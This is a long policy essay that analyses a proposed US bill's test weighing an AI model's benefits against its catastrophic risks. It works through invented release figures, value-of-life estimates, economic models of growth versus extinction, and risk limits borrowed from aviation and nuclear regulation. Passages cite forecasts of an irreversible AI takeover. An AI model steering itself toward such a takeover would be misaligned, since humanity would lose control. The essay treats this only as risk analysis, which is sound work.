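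Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, wants verifiers to be accountable for real-world outcomes. This would work for frequent harms, but a run of safe releases is weak evidence about the risk of catastrophe, so regulators would have to judge the verifier's reasoning instead.

The test may change. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is reworking the bill and may advance it without Obernolte. Trahan published an outline on 19 November but not the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

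### What the definition leaves open

The bill refers to "anticipated benefits" without specifying who must receive them. Revenue is a poor measure of these benefits, though developers will be tempted to use it. If a customer pays $100 for a service that saves her $150, and supplying it costs $30, she gains $50 and the developer gains $70, so the benefit is $120. If she would otherwise have made the same gain from a rival's service, the benefit to society may be close to zero.

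The definition also leaves open whether benefits to foreigners count. Under the federal government's 2003 guidance on cost-benefit analysis, agencies should focus on American citizens and residents and report effects abroad separately, but the bill does not require verifiers to follow it. The definition of catastrophic risk covers the death of "more than 50 people", wherever they live, so it would be odd to ignore benefits to foreign customers.

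A verifier would also need to choose the period over which to count benefits and harms. Most of a model's benefits come in the months before a better one replaces it, but a model that anyone can download may still help attackers years later. Counting only one year of both would make the downloadable model look better than it is.

A developer could make almost any release look good by measuring its model's benefits against a world without AI and its risks against models already on sale. A fair test would use the same baseline for both. It could also compare releasing the model now with releasing it in three months, after more work on safeguards. Under the House text, the only question is whether benefits exceed risks, so a model could pass even if waiting would be much better.

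The comparison also appears to include all benefits but only catastrophic harms. For example, it would include the time a model saved honest users but not thousands of separate frauds committed with its help.

A catastrophic risk must be "foreseeable and material", and the word "material" may matter most. A court might decide that a one-in-a-million chance of disaster is too small to be material. But in American securities law, the Supreme Court held in Basic v. Levinson (1988) that whether a possible event is material depends on both its probability and its magnitude. If a court applied that test here, a tiny chance of human extinction could still be material.

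### "Unreasonable risk" in the state bills

Earlier state bills had a similar test. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm, such as mass casualties. The New York legislature used much the same wording in the RAISE Act it passed in 2025, but the final version dropped it.

Courts in negligence cases usually weigh costs against benefits when deciding whether a risk is unreasonable. Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known formula in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. Under it, a person is negligent if they fail to take a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size.

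Hand's formula compares the cost of an additional precaution with the harm it would prevent, while the FRONTIER test compares a model's total benefits with its total expected harm. Suppose a model brings $20 billion in benefits and has an expected harm of $1.4 billion, and a $100 million safeguard would halve that harm. Hand's formula would require the developer to add the safeguard, because it costs less than the $700 million of expected harm it prevents, but the model would pass the FRONTIER test without it. The state bills could therefore have been stricter than the FRONTIER test on a developer whose model was clearly worth releasing but easy to make safer.

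However, "unreasonable risk" does not always involve weighing benefits against harm. The federal law on toxic chemicals also uses the phrase, and in 1991 an appeals court struck down most of a ban on asbestos, partly because the Environmental Protection Agency had not shown that the benefits justified the costs. In 2016 Congress told the agency to decide whether a risk is unreasonable without considering costs. Courts would probably have applied the negligence meaning to SB 1047, which also required developers to take reasonable care.

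### A release with three risks

Plan B, the invented release in the earlier sections, had one possible catastrophe, and its harm was already given in money. A real release would have several risks, and the worst would be measured in lives. Suppose a new model is worth $20 billion to society over a year, but has a 2 per cent chance of causing a $5 billion cyber incident and a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a million deaths.

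The test compares the benefit with the sum of the expected harms:

expected net benefit = B − Σ pᵢ × (Dᵢ + V × Lᵢ)

B is the benefit. For each possible disaster i, pᵢ is the probability, Dᵢ is the damage in dollars, and Lᵢ is the number of deaths. V is the value of a statistical life, a standard figure economists use to convert deaths into dollars.

The value of a statistical life is estimated from the money people pay or accept for small changes in their risk of death. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $130 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $13 million to prevent one death on average. Much of the evidence comes from the extra wages that workers earn in dangerous jobs. American agencies use figures near $13 million. The Department of Transportation, for example, used $13.7 million for 2024.

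The cyber incident adds 0.02 × $5 billion, or $0.1 billion, to the expected harm. The million deaths add 0.0001 × 1,000,000 × $13 million, or $1.3 billion. The total is $1.4 billion, so the release passes easily. It would still pass if both probabilities were ten times higher.

Now add a one-in-a-million chance that the model leads to human extinction.

| Possible disaster | Probability | Loss | Expected harm at $13m per life | Expected harm at $2m per life |
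|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber incident | 2% | $5bn | $0.1bn | $0.1bn |
| Mass-casualty event | 1 in 10,000 | 1 million lives | $1.3bn | $0.2bn |
| Human extinction | 1 in 1,000,000 | 8 billion lives | $104bn | $16bn |
| Total | | | $105.4bn | $16.3bn |

The release fails at $13 million per life, where the expected harm is more than five times the benefit, but passes at $2 million. The lower figure would be roughly the world average if willingness to pay for safety rose in proportion to income, since average income worldwide is about a sixth of the American level.

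The calculation can value each person's added risk of death without putting a dollar value on the human race. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction gives every person on Earth an extra one-in-a-million chance of dying. At $13 million per life, each person would want $13 to accept that risk. The $20 billion benefit comes to $2.50 per person, so the release is a bad deal on average. At $2 million per life, each person would want $2, so the release is a good deal on average.

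The answer also depends on whose lives the verifier counts. If it counted only the about 340 million people who live in the United States, the extinction risk would add $4.4 billion instead of $104 billion. The total would be at most $5.8 billion, and the release would pass even at $13 million per life. Ignoring 96 per cent of the victims would be hard to defend, but an agency following the usual domestic focus could do so.

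A verifier can also solve for the extinction probability at which the release breaks even:

p = ($20 billion − $1.4 billion) ÷ (8 billion × $13 million) ≈ 1.8 in ten million

If each life is valued at $2 million, the break-even chance of extinction is about 12 in ten million. The decision depends on whether the actual chance is above or below thresholds like this one.

### Economic models of growth against catastrophe

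Economists have studied the same trade-off for AI as a whole. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones of Stanford supposes that using AI raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent annual risk of extinction. Society can stop using AI at any time, ending both the growth and the risk, and Jones asks when it should do so.

In Jones's model, one more year of AI raises consumption permanently by 10 per cent, but everyone loses 1 per cent of their future in expectation. Jones uses estimates of the value of a statistical life to value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. Losing 1 per cent of the future is therefore about as bad as a 6 per cent cut in consumption, which is smaller than the 10 per cent gain, so the extra year is worth it. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. They should stop using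 AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the gain and the loss are then equal.

The stopping date depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If doubling consumption always adds the same amount to well-being, a standard assumption called log utility, society should continue for 40 years. By then people would be 55 times richer and would have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. If each doubling adds half as much as the last, society should stop after about four and a half years, when people would be 57 per cent richer and would have run a 4 per cent risk of extinction.

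Under the second assumption, well-being has a ceiling, so even unlimited wealth would justify only a limited risk of extinction. On these numbers, people are now six-sevenths of the way to that ceiling, so they should accept at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction in exchange for unlimited wealth.

These risks are far larger than the 1.8 in ten million at which the invented release breaks even. Most of the gap arises because Jones's gains last for ever, while the release's benefit lasts a year. If the release raised world output by $20 billion every year from now on, that would be a permanent gain of about 0.017 per cent. Dividing by six, as in Jones's model, gives an acceptable extinction risk of roughly 3 in 100,000, more than 150 times the one-year figure. The rest arises because the break-even calculation values every life at the American rate, whereas Jones values life in proportion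 to consumption.

The shorter period seems right for a single release. Refusing a release would rarely mean losing the model's abilities for ever, because its developer could fix the problem or a competitor could offer something similar within months. A verifier should therefore not accept the large risks that growth models allow when judging one product. The decision in Jones's model is closer to one that would end AI progress altogether.

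*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, 2024) models how fast to adopt a technology when society is still learning whether it is dangerous. Many sectors of the economy can switch to a more productive technology that may turn out to make a disaster possible. After a disaster, some sectors may be unable to switch back. The longer no disaster happens, the more confident people become that the technology is safe.

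Regulators can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to learn from years without an accident. Suppose they think there is a 10 per cent chance that a technology has a dangerous flaw, and that such a flaw would cause an accident in any given year with a probability of 20 per cent. After five years without an accident, the chance that the flaw exists falls to about 3.5 per cent.

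Acemoglu and Lensman find that adoption should start slowly and speed up. They also find that if the damage is proportional to the technology's productivity, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it more slowly. A more productive technology would do more harm if misused, so it is more valuable to learn about it before it spreads. Companies adopt too quickly when they do not bear all the damage from a disaster. A uniform rule helps but is generally not enough, because the best pace differs between sectors.

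This is a reason for caution early on, but only if regulators can learn before the worst happens. They will learn something from an accident that a hospital or bank survives, but an extinction risk gives no such warning, and five years without an incident would be little evidence about a risk of one in a million.

Later work has mostly supported spending more on safety. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones observes that the United States in effect gave up about 4 per cent of a year's output to fight Covid-19, which threatened to kill about 0.3 per cent of the population. At $10 million per statistical life, a person would pay $100,000, more than average American output per head, to avoid a 1 per cent chance of dying. According to *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, Jones's model justifies spending 1 to 5 per cent of national output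 a year on reducing existential risk from AI. It justifies the lower figure even with no weight on future generations.

Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) compares the welfare people could expect in scenarios ranging from extinction to extreme abundance. It similarly concludes that even low probabilities of catastrophe justify large investments in safety, and that in some cases people would prefer not to develop the most powerful AI at all.

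Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell give the main argument on the other side in *Existential Risk and Growth*. As people get richer, they become willing to spend more on safety, so faster growth can make a society safe sooner. Stagnation could leave it stuck for longer with dangerous technologies and too little money to control them. But their result assumes that governments respond sensibly to risk. A verifier with a year's notice can also learn little from it about whether one model should go on sale in March or June.

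### A probability nobody can measure

The obvious objection to the invented release is that nobody can tell a one-in-a-million chance of extinction from one in ten million, yet the release fails the test at the first probability and passes at the second. Murray and colleagues' estimates for ransomware covered a 200-fold range despite years of data, and there are no data on extinction by AI. For asteroids, geologists can use craters to estimate that an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs happens about once in 100 million years. The break-even probability for the release is 18 times the yearly chance of such an impact.

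Averaging expert opinions makes the problem worse. Suppose nine out of ten experts put the chance of extinction at one in a billion, and the tenth puts it at one in 100,000. The average is about one in a million, and the release fails because of one person's estimate. Expected value is supposed to work this way, since a 10 per cent chance that the pessimist is right is serious. But it means a verifier can often decide the result by choosing which experts to ask.

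One reply is that a company releasing the model is acting as if the chance of extinction were below 1.8 in ten million, or as if a life were worth less than $13 million, even if it refuses to estimate that chance. A verifier could publish this break-even probability and ask the developer for reasons to think the true risk is lower. Federal agencies already use break-even analysis when they cannot quantify an important effect.

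This reply seems right but limited. It shows what a decision-maker has to believe, but not whether that belief is justified. If the plausible probabilities run from one in a billion to 1 in 100,000, the break-even figure falls within that range and the test can't settle the decision. But for the cyber incident and the mass-casualty event, the range would have to be very wide to change the result. The benefit test is therefore much more useful for large, familiar harms than for the very worst ones.

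### When the expected loss is infinite

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman showed in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that the expected loss can be infinite even when every individual disaster is very unlikely.

If each possible loss in a series is ten times larger than the last but also ten times less likely, each adds the same amount to the expected loss. For example, a 1 in 100 chance of losing $10 billion adds $100 million, and so does a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $100 billion. If there is no largest loss, the total grows without limit. If each loss is only five times less likely than the last, each adds twice as much as the one before. Statisticians call a distribution fat-tailed when the probability of extreme outcomes falls this slowly.

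Weitzman's "dismal theorem" concerns how much a society should give up now to have a little more in a bad future. Weitzman assumed that extra consumption becomes more valuable without limit as people approach having nothing, as in the usual models of utility. He also assumed that people's estimates of how bad the future could be have a fat tail because their data are limited. The value of extra consumption in the worst futures then rises faster than the probability of those futures falls. Its average value across possible futures is therefore infinite, so society should be willing to give up almost everything.

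The climate economist William Nordhaus replied in 2011 that the theorem holds only under special conditions, and that people do not pay unlimited amounts to avoid tiny risks. Robert Pindyck pointed out the same year that the infinity disappears if the value of extra consumption has an upper limit. Weitzman knew this and had proposed a limit himself, based on the value of a statistical life, but he argued that the answer then depends heavily on where the limit is.

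The same is true of the invented release. Extinction puts an upper limit on the number of deaths, so the expected harm is finite. But the extinction entry accounts for 99 per cent of the total in the table, and its size depends on what counts as lost. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that extinction is much worse than the death of almost everyone because it also prevents all future generations. If 130 million people were born every year for the next thousand years, and their lives counted equally, the loss would be about 138 billion lives. The break-even probability would fall from 1.8 in ten million to about 1 in 100 million.

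Ian Martin and Pindyck offer a more practical reply in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015). A society faces many possible catastrophes, including pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Paying to prevent each one might pass a cost-benefit test on its own, but paying to prevent all of them could use up most of the society's income. It may be best to prevent some and accept the risk of others. For AI, this means a regulator should not treat an enormous expected loss as a reason to give up unlimited benefits, because some of those benefits could have paid for protection against other catastrophes.

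### Benefits that save lives

In the invented release, the harms are deaths and the benefits are dollars, but better AI might also save lives, for example by speeding up drug discovery or helping doctors make fewer mistakes. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, and the mass-casualty event adds another 100. The total of 8,100 is about the number of people who die worldwide every 70 minutes. If the model would save more lives than that, its benefits would outweigh its harms on deaths alone, whatever value the verifier puts on a life.

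In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applies this reasoning to AI far more capable than people. He compares building it to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die. If a person has 40 years left and AI could extend that to 1,400, she would live longer on average by accepting any risk of death below about 97 per cent. Doubling lifespans also raises the acceptable risk in Jones's model. Under the assumptions that gave a limit of one in seven, it rises to four in seven if future years count as much as present ones.

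Bostrom's argument is sound within its limits, and a test that counted only the deaths a model caused would be biased against release. But his calculation compares building the technology with never having it. If a delay of a few months would reduce the risk, the relevant loss is the deaths in those months that the technology could have prevented. Bostrom accepts that some delay can be worthwhile when it greatly improves safety. He also counts only people alive now, and including future generations would make extinction much worse.

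Timing matters for ordinary releases as well. A model that suggests a promising drug in January will save nobody that year if clinical trials take eight years, so a verifier using a one-year period would record no benefit. Over a longer period, the verifier would count only the benefit of having the model earlier. If a three-month wait delays a drug that saves 40,000 people a year by three months, 10,000 lives are lost, which would outweigh the 8,100 expected deaths.

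Whether a model will lead to a life-saving drug is as hard to establish as the chance that it will cause extinction. Developers have an incentive to claim that their models will cure diseases, and a verifier who accepts speculative cures but demands solid evidence of speculative catastrophes is biased towards approval. The FRONTIER definition includes the probability of benefits as well as harms, so a 1-in-100 chance of a drug that would save 10,000 extra lives should count as 100 lives.

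## Setting a limit on catastrophic risk

A regulator can also set a fixed limit on risk and refuse any activity that exceeds it, however large the benefits. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the decision-making guide of Britain's Health and Safety Executive, bases this rule on the idea that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. An expected-value test does not guarantee that protection, because large enough benefits can outweigh any number of expected deaths, even if the people who die are not the ones who benefit. In the invented release, customers would get most of the $20 billion in benefits, while eight billion people, most of them not customers, would share the risk.

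With a limit, the regulator also doesn't have to judge benefits, which developers have a strong incentive to exaggerate. But someone has to choose the limit, and the regulator still needs an estimate of the risk to compare with it.

### How aviation and nuclear regulators chose their limits

Under American aviation guidance, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely must have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Regulators derived this figure from accident records. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. New designs were to do no worse, so all system faults together could cause at most one serious accident per ten million flight-hours. Regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided this limit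 equally among them.

Aircraft engineers estimate the risk of a catastrophic failure by multiplying the failure rates of independent backups, rather than by flying a test aircraft for a billion hours. If three systems each fail once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. AI developers can't do this, because a model has no set of independent parts with known failure rates.

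British nuclear regulators use two limits. Koessler and colleagues report that a plant's risk to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 a year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. HSE suggests the same limits for industry in general, with a looser upper limit of 1 in 1,000 for workers. It defends the lower limit by noting that people already face a risk of death of about 1 in 100 a year, averaged over a lifetime, and that electricity kills about one person in a million each year.

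The American nuclear safety goals, first issued in 1983, also start from everyday risks. A plant should raise the risk of accidental death for people living within a mile of it by no more than a thousandth. Accidents kill roughly 1 American in 2,000 each year, so the limit on added risk is about 1 in 2 million a year. A similar goal covers cancer deaths over a wider area. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses the goals mainly to decide whether to impose new safety requirements on all plants, rather than to approve or reject individual reactors. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), it also requires designers to show that they expect a reactor to have a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years.

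Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied their risk limits from other industries or countries, and that few had done a systematic cost-benefit analysis. The American nuclear regulator compared nuclear power with coal, its main competitor. Frontier AI has no obvious competitor, so Koessler and colleagues think regulators may have to weigh costs and benefits when they choose a limit for it.

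### Stricter limits for larger disasters

A limit on each person's risk would not stop the hypothetical release. A 1 in 10,000 chance of a million deaths means 100 expected deaths among eight billion people, or a risk of 1 in 80 million for each person. Adding the one-in-a-million chance of extinction raises each person's risk to only about one in a million, which is at the edge of the "broadly acceptable" band and a hundredth of the British upper limit.

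HSE recognises that an activity can pose a small risk to each person and still be unacceptable because of the number of people it could kill at once. Regulators therefore draw F-N curves, which plot the frequency, F, of accidents that kill N or more people against N. The curves slope downwards, so the more people an accident could kill, the rarer it has to be.

Britain's benchmark is one point on such a curve. The risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk from a cluster of oil and gas installations just tolerable after improvements. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical sites and since withdrawn, extends the benchmark to other death tolls in proportion, so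 an accident that kills twice as many people must be half as likely. Dutch guidance for hazardous sites is stricter, requiring an accident that kills ten times as many people to be a hundred times less likely.

| Deaths in one event | British benchmark, extended in proportion | Dutch guidance, extended |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 a year | 1 in 2.5 million a year |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |
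| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 million billion |
| 8 billion | 1 in 800 billion | 1 in 64,000 billion billion |

With extinction risk left out, the invented release easily passed the expected-value test, with $20 billion in benefits against $1.4 billion in expected harm. But it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a million deaths, so it fails the British limit by a factor of 10,000 and the Dutch limit by a factor of 100 billion. To meet the British limit, its safeguards would have to stop 99.99 per cent of the attacks that would otherwise succeed.

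These extensions go far beyond what the regulators had in mind. HSE warns that its benchmark applies directly only to major industrial sites and may not suit even the risk of a dam bursting. A chemical plant also serves a smaller market than an AI model, which is a reason to allow the model more risk. Even for much smaller accidents, regulators disagree by large factors. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite a British limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for transporting dangerous substances and a Swiss limit of 1 in a billion for fixed installations and tunnels.

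Britain has not treated its benchmark as an absolute bar either. HSE later estimated that about 50 of roughly 1,400 major sites exceeded it, and the withdrawn guidance told inspectors not to enforce improvements solely because an accident could kill many people. Site owners were to make the cheaper improvements voluntarily.

During the Second World War, physicists worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere and cause human extinction. Arthur Compton, who led part of the bomb project, reportedly said in a 1959 interview that he would have stopped if the chance had been above about three in a million. Hans Bethe, who did the calculations, objected that he had found ignition to be impossible, not merely unlikely. The invented release's one-in-a-million risk would be within Compton's limit but would exceed the extended British limit by a factor of 800,000.

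### The middle band

If a risk falls between the two British limits, the operator must make it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). This means adopting any further safety measure unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the harm prevented.

The withdrawn HSE guidance tries to put a number on "grossly". An inspector divides the cost of a measure by the monetary value of the harm it would prevent. In ordinary cost-benefit analysis, an operator can refuse a measure if this ratio is above 1. The guidance assumes that this cut-off should rise as the risk approaches the upper limit, and mentions a suggested maximum of 10.

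Suppose a safeguard would halve the hypothetical release's expected harm, a reduction of $700 million. Under Hand's negligence formula, the developer would have to pay up to $700 million for it. In the middle band, at a ratio of 10, that limit would rise to $7 billion, more than a third of the model's total benefit. This is strict, but the developer could still release the model.

In practice, the middle band constrains most industries more than the upper limits do. HSE says that these limits "rarely bite", because most industries keep risks well below them. In 1999/2000, for example, about 1 construction worker in 21,000 died at work, against a limit of 1 in 1,000. Critics of ALARP complain that it is vague and makes companies too cautious. It would be vaguer still for AI, which lacks the decades of established good practice that inspectors of chemical plants can start from.

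Under the British arrangement, a fixed limit rules out extreme risks, and below it regulators compare costs with benefits but lean towards safety. This seems a better model for frontier AI than a fixed limit or a cost-benefit test alone, provided that assessors can tell which side of the limit a model falls on. They probably could not do so with a limit of 1 in 100 million.

### Dividing a limit among releases

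A limit on the risk from each plant or product does not cap the total risk. If each of about 95 American reactors only just met the figure of one core meltdown in 10,000 years, the country would expect one about every 105 years. Doubling the number of reactors would halve that interval.

Suppose developers release 20 frontier models a year, and society accepts a 1 in 100 million yearly chance that together they cause a million deaths. Each model's equal share of that risk is 1 in 2 billion, and the hypothetical release's risk is 200,000 times that. If the regulator instead allowed every release the full 1 in 100 million, the total risk allowed would be 1 in 5 million. Models also stay in use after their first year. If each lasted three years, 60 would be in use at once, and the equal share would fall to 1 in 6 billion.

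Equal shares are simple, but a harmless model would leave most of its share unused while the regulator refused a more useful and slightly riskier one. Developers could also split one model into several releases to collect several shares. If the regulator gave each company a share instead, every new entrant would make the others' shares smaller.

A similar question arises within each release, where a regulator can limit each type of risk separately or limit their total. American launch regulators used to set separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast. In 2016 they replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, about the same total. A launch company can now accept more risk from debris if it cuts the risk from blast. An AI developer could not soundly make the same trade between biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, because its estimates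 of the three are not equally reliable.

The regulator must also choose the period the limit covers. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months would fit the business cycle, but note that an attacker may take several years to develop a biological weapon, so a one-year limit would miss some of the harm.

### The limits that AI developers follow now

No government has set a numerical limit of this kind for frontier AI. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports that no major jurisdiction has publicly set acceptable failure rates even for the uses of AI that regulators class as high-risk. It calls for a public process like the one that produced aviation's one-in-a-billion limit, but says this will be harder for AI because AI is spreading into work, such as emergency response, that has no accident record or agreed failure rate.

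The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is the closest thing to an official rule on accepting risk. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act. The second draft, quoted in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, asked companies to state the conditions under which they would not proceed because of "insufficient mitigations".

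In the final version, a company must define measurable tiers for each of the main systemic risks. It must base the tiers on what a model can do, may add estimates of risk, and must include at least one tier that the model has not reached. It must also explain why its criteria make the risk acceptable and leave a safety margin for uncertainty. It may go ahead only if it finds each risk, and all of them together, acceptable. Otherwise it must take further measures, which can include holding back or withdrawing the model.

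The code doesn't mention a probability or a number of deaths. One company could tolerate a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe and another 1 in a million, and both could write careful criteria based on capabilities. Outsiders might not be able to tell which company accepted more risk.

Companies' own frameworks have the same gap. In Seoul in 2024, 16 developers promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" without adequate safeguards. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored Google DeepMind's framework 4 per cent on setting a risk tolerance, the most risk a company will accept. DeepMind's framework refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale" without saying what "severe" means. OpenAI's 2025 framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but attaches no probability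 to it.

This had changed little by autumn 2026. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) found that thresholds were still mostly qualitative or based on capabilities, and that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" for makers of biological weapons were too imprecise to enforce consistently. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that without a level of risk that society has agreed to accept, developers can use the language of nuclear and defence safety to describe thresholds that nobody can verify.

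The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) polled 166 experts in 2024. They generally agreed that several groups should be involved in setting the thresholds, rather than companies or governments alone.

### One per cent a month

*How to pace the US frontier*, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in August 2026, contains the most concrete limit proposed since 2025. It suggests that the government could require each company to incur "less than 1% existential risk per month". Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk for a coming period, and the government would take a weighted average of their estimates.

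The group based the number on what it thinks is achievable, not on what people would accept. In its example, AI takes a year and a half to go from fully automating software engineering to outperforming the best human experts at nearly everything. At full speed, the chance of an irreversible AI takeover would be 75 per cent. Regulation might reduce that to about 40 per cent while keeping the United States ahead of China. Three companies that each ran a 1 per cent risk every month would together reach a 40 per cent risk after about 17 months.

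The AI Futures Project itself calls this threshold "enormously high" and contrasts it with the aviation figure. A 1 per cent risk spread over a month is about 14 in a million per hour, which is 14,000 times the limit for one type of aircraft failure, and the outcome would be far worse than a crash. The invented release, with its one-in-a-million chance of extinction, would use only a ten-thousandth of a month's allowance. The threshold is useful mainly for showing how far a limit based on feasibility can be from one based on public tolerance.

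Any limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, and the AI Futures Project expects them to put pressure on assessors. Companies may not need to lie to get a low estimate. If an estimate multiplies the probabilities of eight steps, understating each by a factor of about three lowers the result 10,000-fold without making any single step look unreasonable. That would be enough to bring the hypothetical release under the British limit. Regulators may therefore have to make their own estimates, which takes expertise that few of them have.

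Many experts made a similar objection to nuclear limits. In its document on the tolerability of risks from nuclear power stations, HSE recalls that they considered the risks too uncertain to quantify and too difficult for the public to grasp. It published figures anyway because it thought people should have an accurate account of the risks. But reactor engineers could at least study many past failures of pumps and valves.

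### Averaging the worst outcomes

Some rules fall between averaging every outcome and setting a fixed limit. One averages only the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5 per cent. Financial regulators call the result expected shortfall, or conditional value at risk.

If the invented release happened 100,000 times, leaving out extinction, 2,000 cases would lead to the $5 billion cyber incident and 10 would each lead to a million deaths. At $13 million per life, a million deaths come to $13 trillion. The harm in the worst 5 per cent, or 5,000 cases, adds up to $140 trillion, an average of $28 billion per case. This is more than the $20 billion benefit, so the release fails.

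| Outcomes averaged | Average harm | Does the $20bn benefit exceed it? |
|---|---|---|
| All | $1.4bn | Yes |
| Worst 10% | $14bn | Yes |
| Worst 5% | $28bn | No |
| Worst 1% | $135bn | No |

Banks used to report a different figure, value at risk, which is the loss that only the worst 5 per cent (or 1 per cent) of outcomes exceed. For this release, the 5 per cent figure would be zero, because more than 95 per cent of cases involve no harm. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, replaced value at risk with expected shortfall in its rules for trading losses.

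The case for this approach is that society takes each gamble only once. A casino can rely on its average because it takes thousands of bets and survives the bad ones, but a country that has lost a million people cannot make up for the loss with the benefits of the next 9,999 releases. Unlike a fixed limit, the approach also allows the release of a much more valuable model. If the benefit were $30 billion, the release would pass at 5 per cent.

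However, when the combined probability of all the disasters is below the chosen share, the method only multiplies the expected harm by a constant. Averaging the worst 5 per cent of outcomes multiplies it by 20. A regulator could reach the same decision by requiring benefits of at least 20 times the expected harm, which would be easier to explain. The method also does not correct a bad probability estimate, and nobody has a principled way to choose 5 per cent over 10.

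### Worst cases and irreversible harm

A regulator could ignore probabilities and choose the option with the least bad worst outcome. The worst outcome of releasing the invented model is human extinction, while refusing it loses at most $20 billion. The regulator would therefore refuse, even if the chance of extinction were one in a trillion.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, building on John Rawls, argued in 2006 that this is reasonable only when decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, some outcomes are unacceptable, and the decision-makers care little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees. Extinction by AI meets the first two conditions. Whether the third holds depends on the model. Few people would risk much for cheaper customer service, but someone with cancer cares a great deal about getting a drug a year earlier.

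The rule also cannot settle a decision in which the worst case of refusing approval is itself catastrophic. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building AI either deprives people of its benefits or "places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Amodei runs Anthropic, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but the logic is sound. A regulator that counts the risk of a released model causing extinction should also count the risk of a pandemic that the model might have helped to stop.

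The precautionary principle has the same difficulty in its strong form, under which nobody may start an activity until they have proved it safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that this forbids every option, because inaction carries risks too. Under the weaker version that governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This allows a regulator to act before it has proof, but does not specify how much it should spend.

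Economists argue that waiting has value when a release could cause irreversible harm and the company can use the time to learn. A company that waits can still release the model later, but it cannot undo a disaster after releasing the model.

If each life is valued at $2 million, the invented release with its extinction risk passes by $3.7 billion. Suppose the one-in-a-million chance of extinction comes from a possible flaw. The model has a 1 in 10 chance of having the flaw, and if it does, the chance of extinction is 1 in 100,000. Three months of testing would show whether the flaw exists but would forgo a quarter of the year's benefit. Nine times in ten, the company would then release a model worth $15 billion, with $0.3 billion of expected harm from the other risks. Otherwise it would hold the model back. The expected gain from testing first is 0.9 × $14.7 billion, or about $13.2 billion,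 more than three times the gain from releasing at once. If the tests could not detect the flaw, waiting would only reduce the benefit.

The opinion piece *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* (Common Dreams, 2026) adds that nobody can pay compensation for an existential harm, so the law has to control AI beforehand through licensing and testing.

A milder approach is to choose precautions that people would not regret if the danger never appeared. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (August 2026), Fist, Khan and colleagues would restrict only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and only in ways that would do little damage if the risk proves unlikely. They also want to avoid disadvantaging more cautious developers and countries. This is a good test for reporting rules and research funding, but a regulator deciding whether to block a $20 billion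 product risks a large loss either way.

### When a limit and a deadline conflict

How much is lost by being cautious depends on how fast safety improves during a delay. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies a government that promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to delay AI by no more than a year, the time in which a rival might catch up. Gan bases the numbers on the AI Futures Project's judgements.

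Without safety research, the final model's monthly risk would be about 57 times the ceiling. Researchers would have to halve the risk nearly six times to bring it below the ceiling. If a company used all its computing power for safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the whole reduction would take about 17 months. The company has 30 months, which is the 18 that development would take at full speed plus the 12 of permitted delay.

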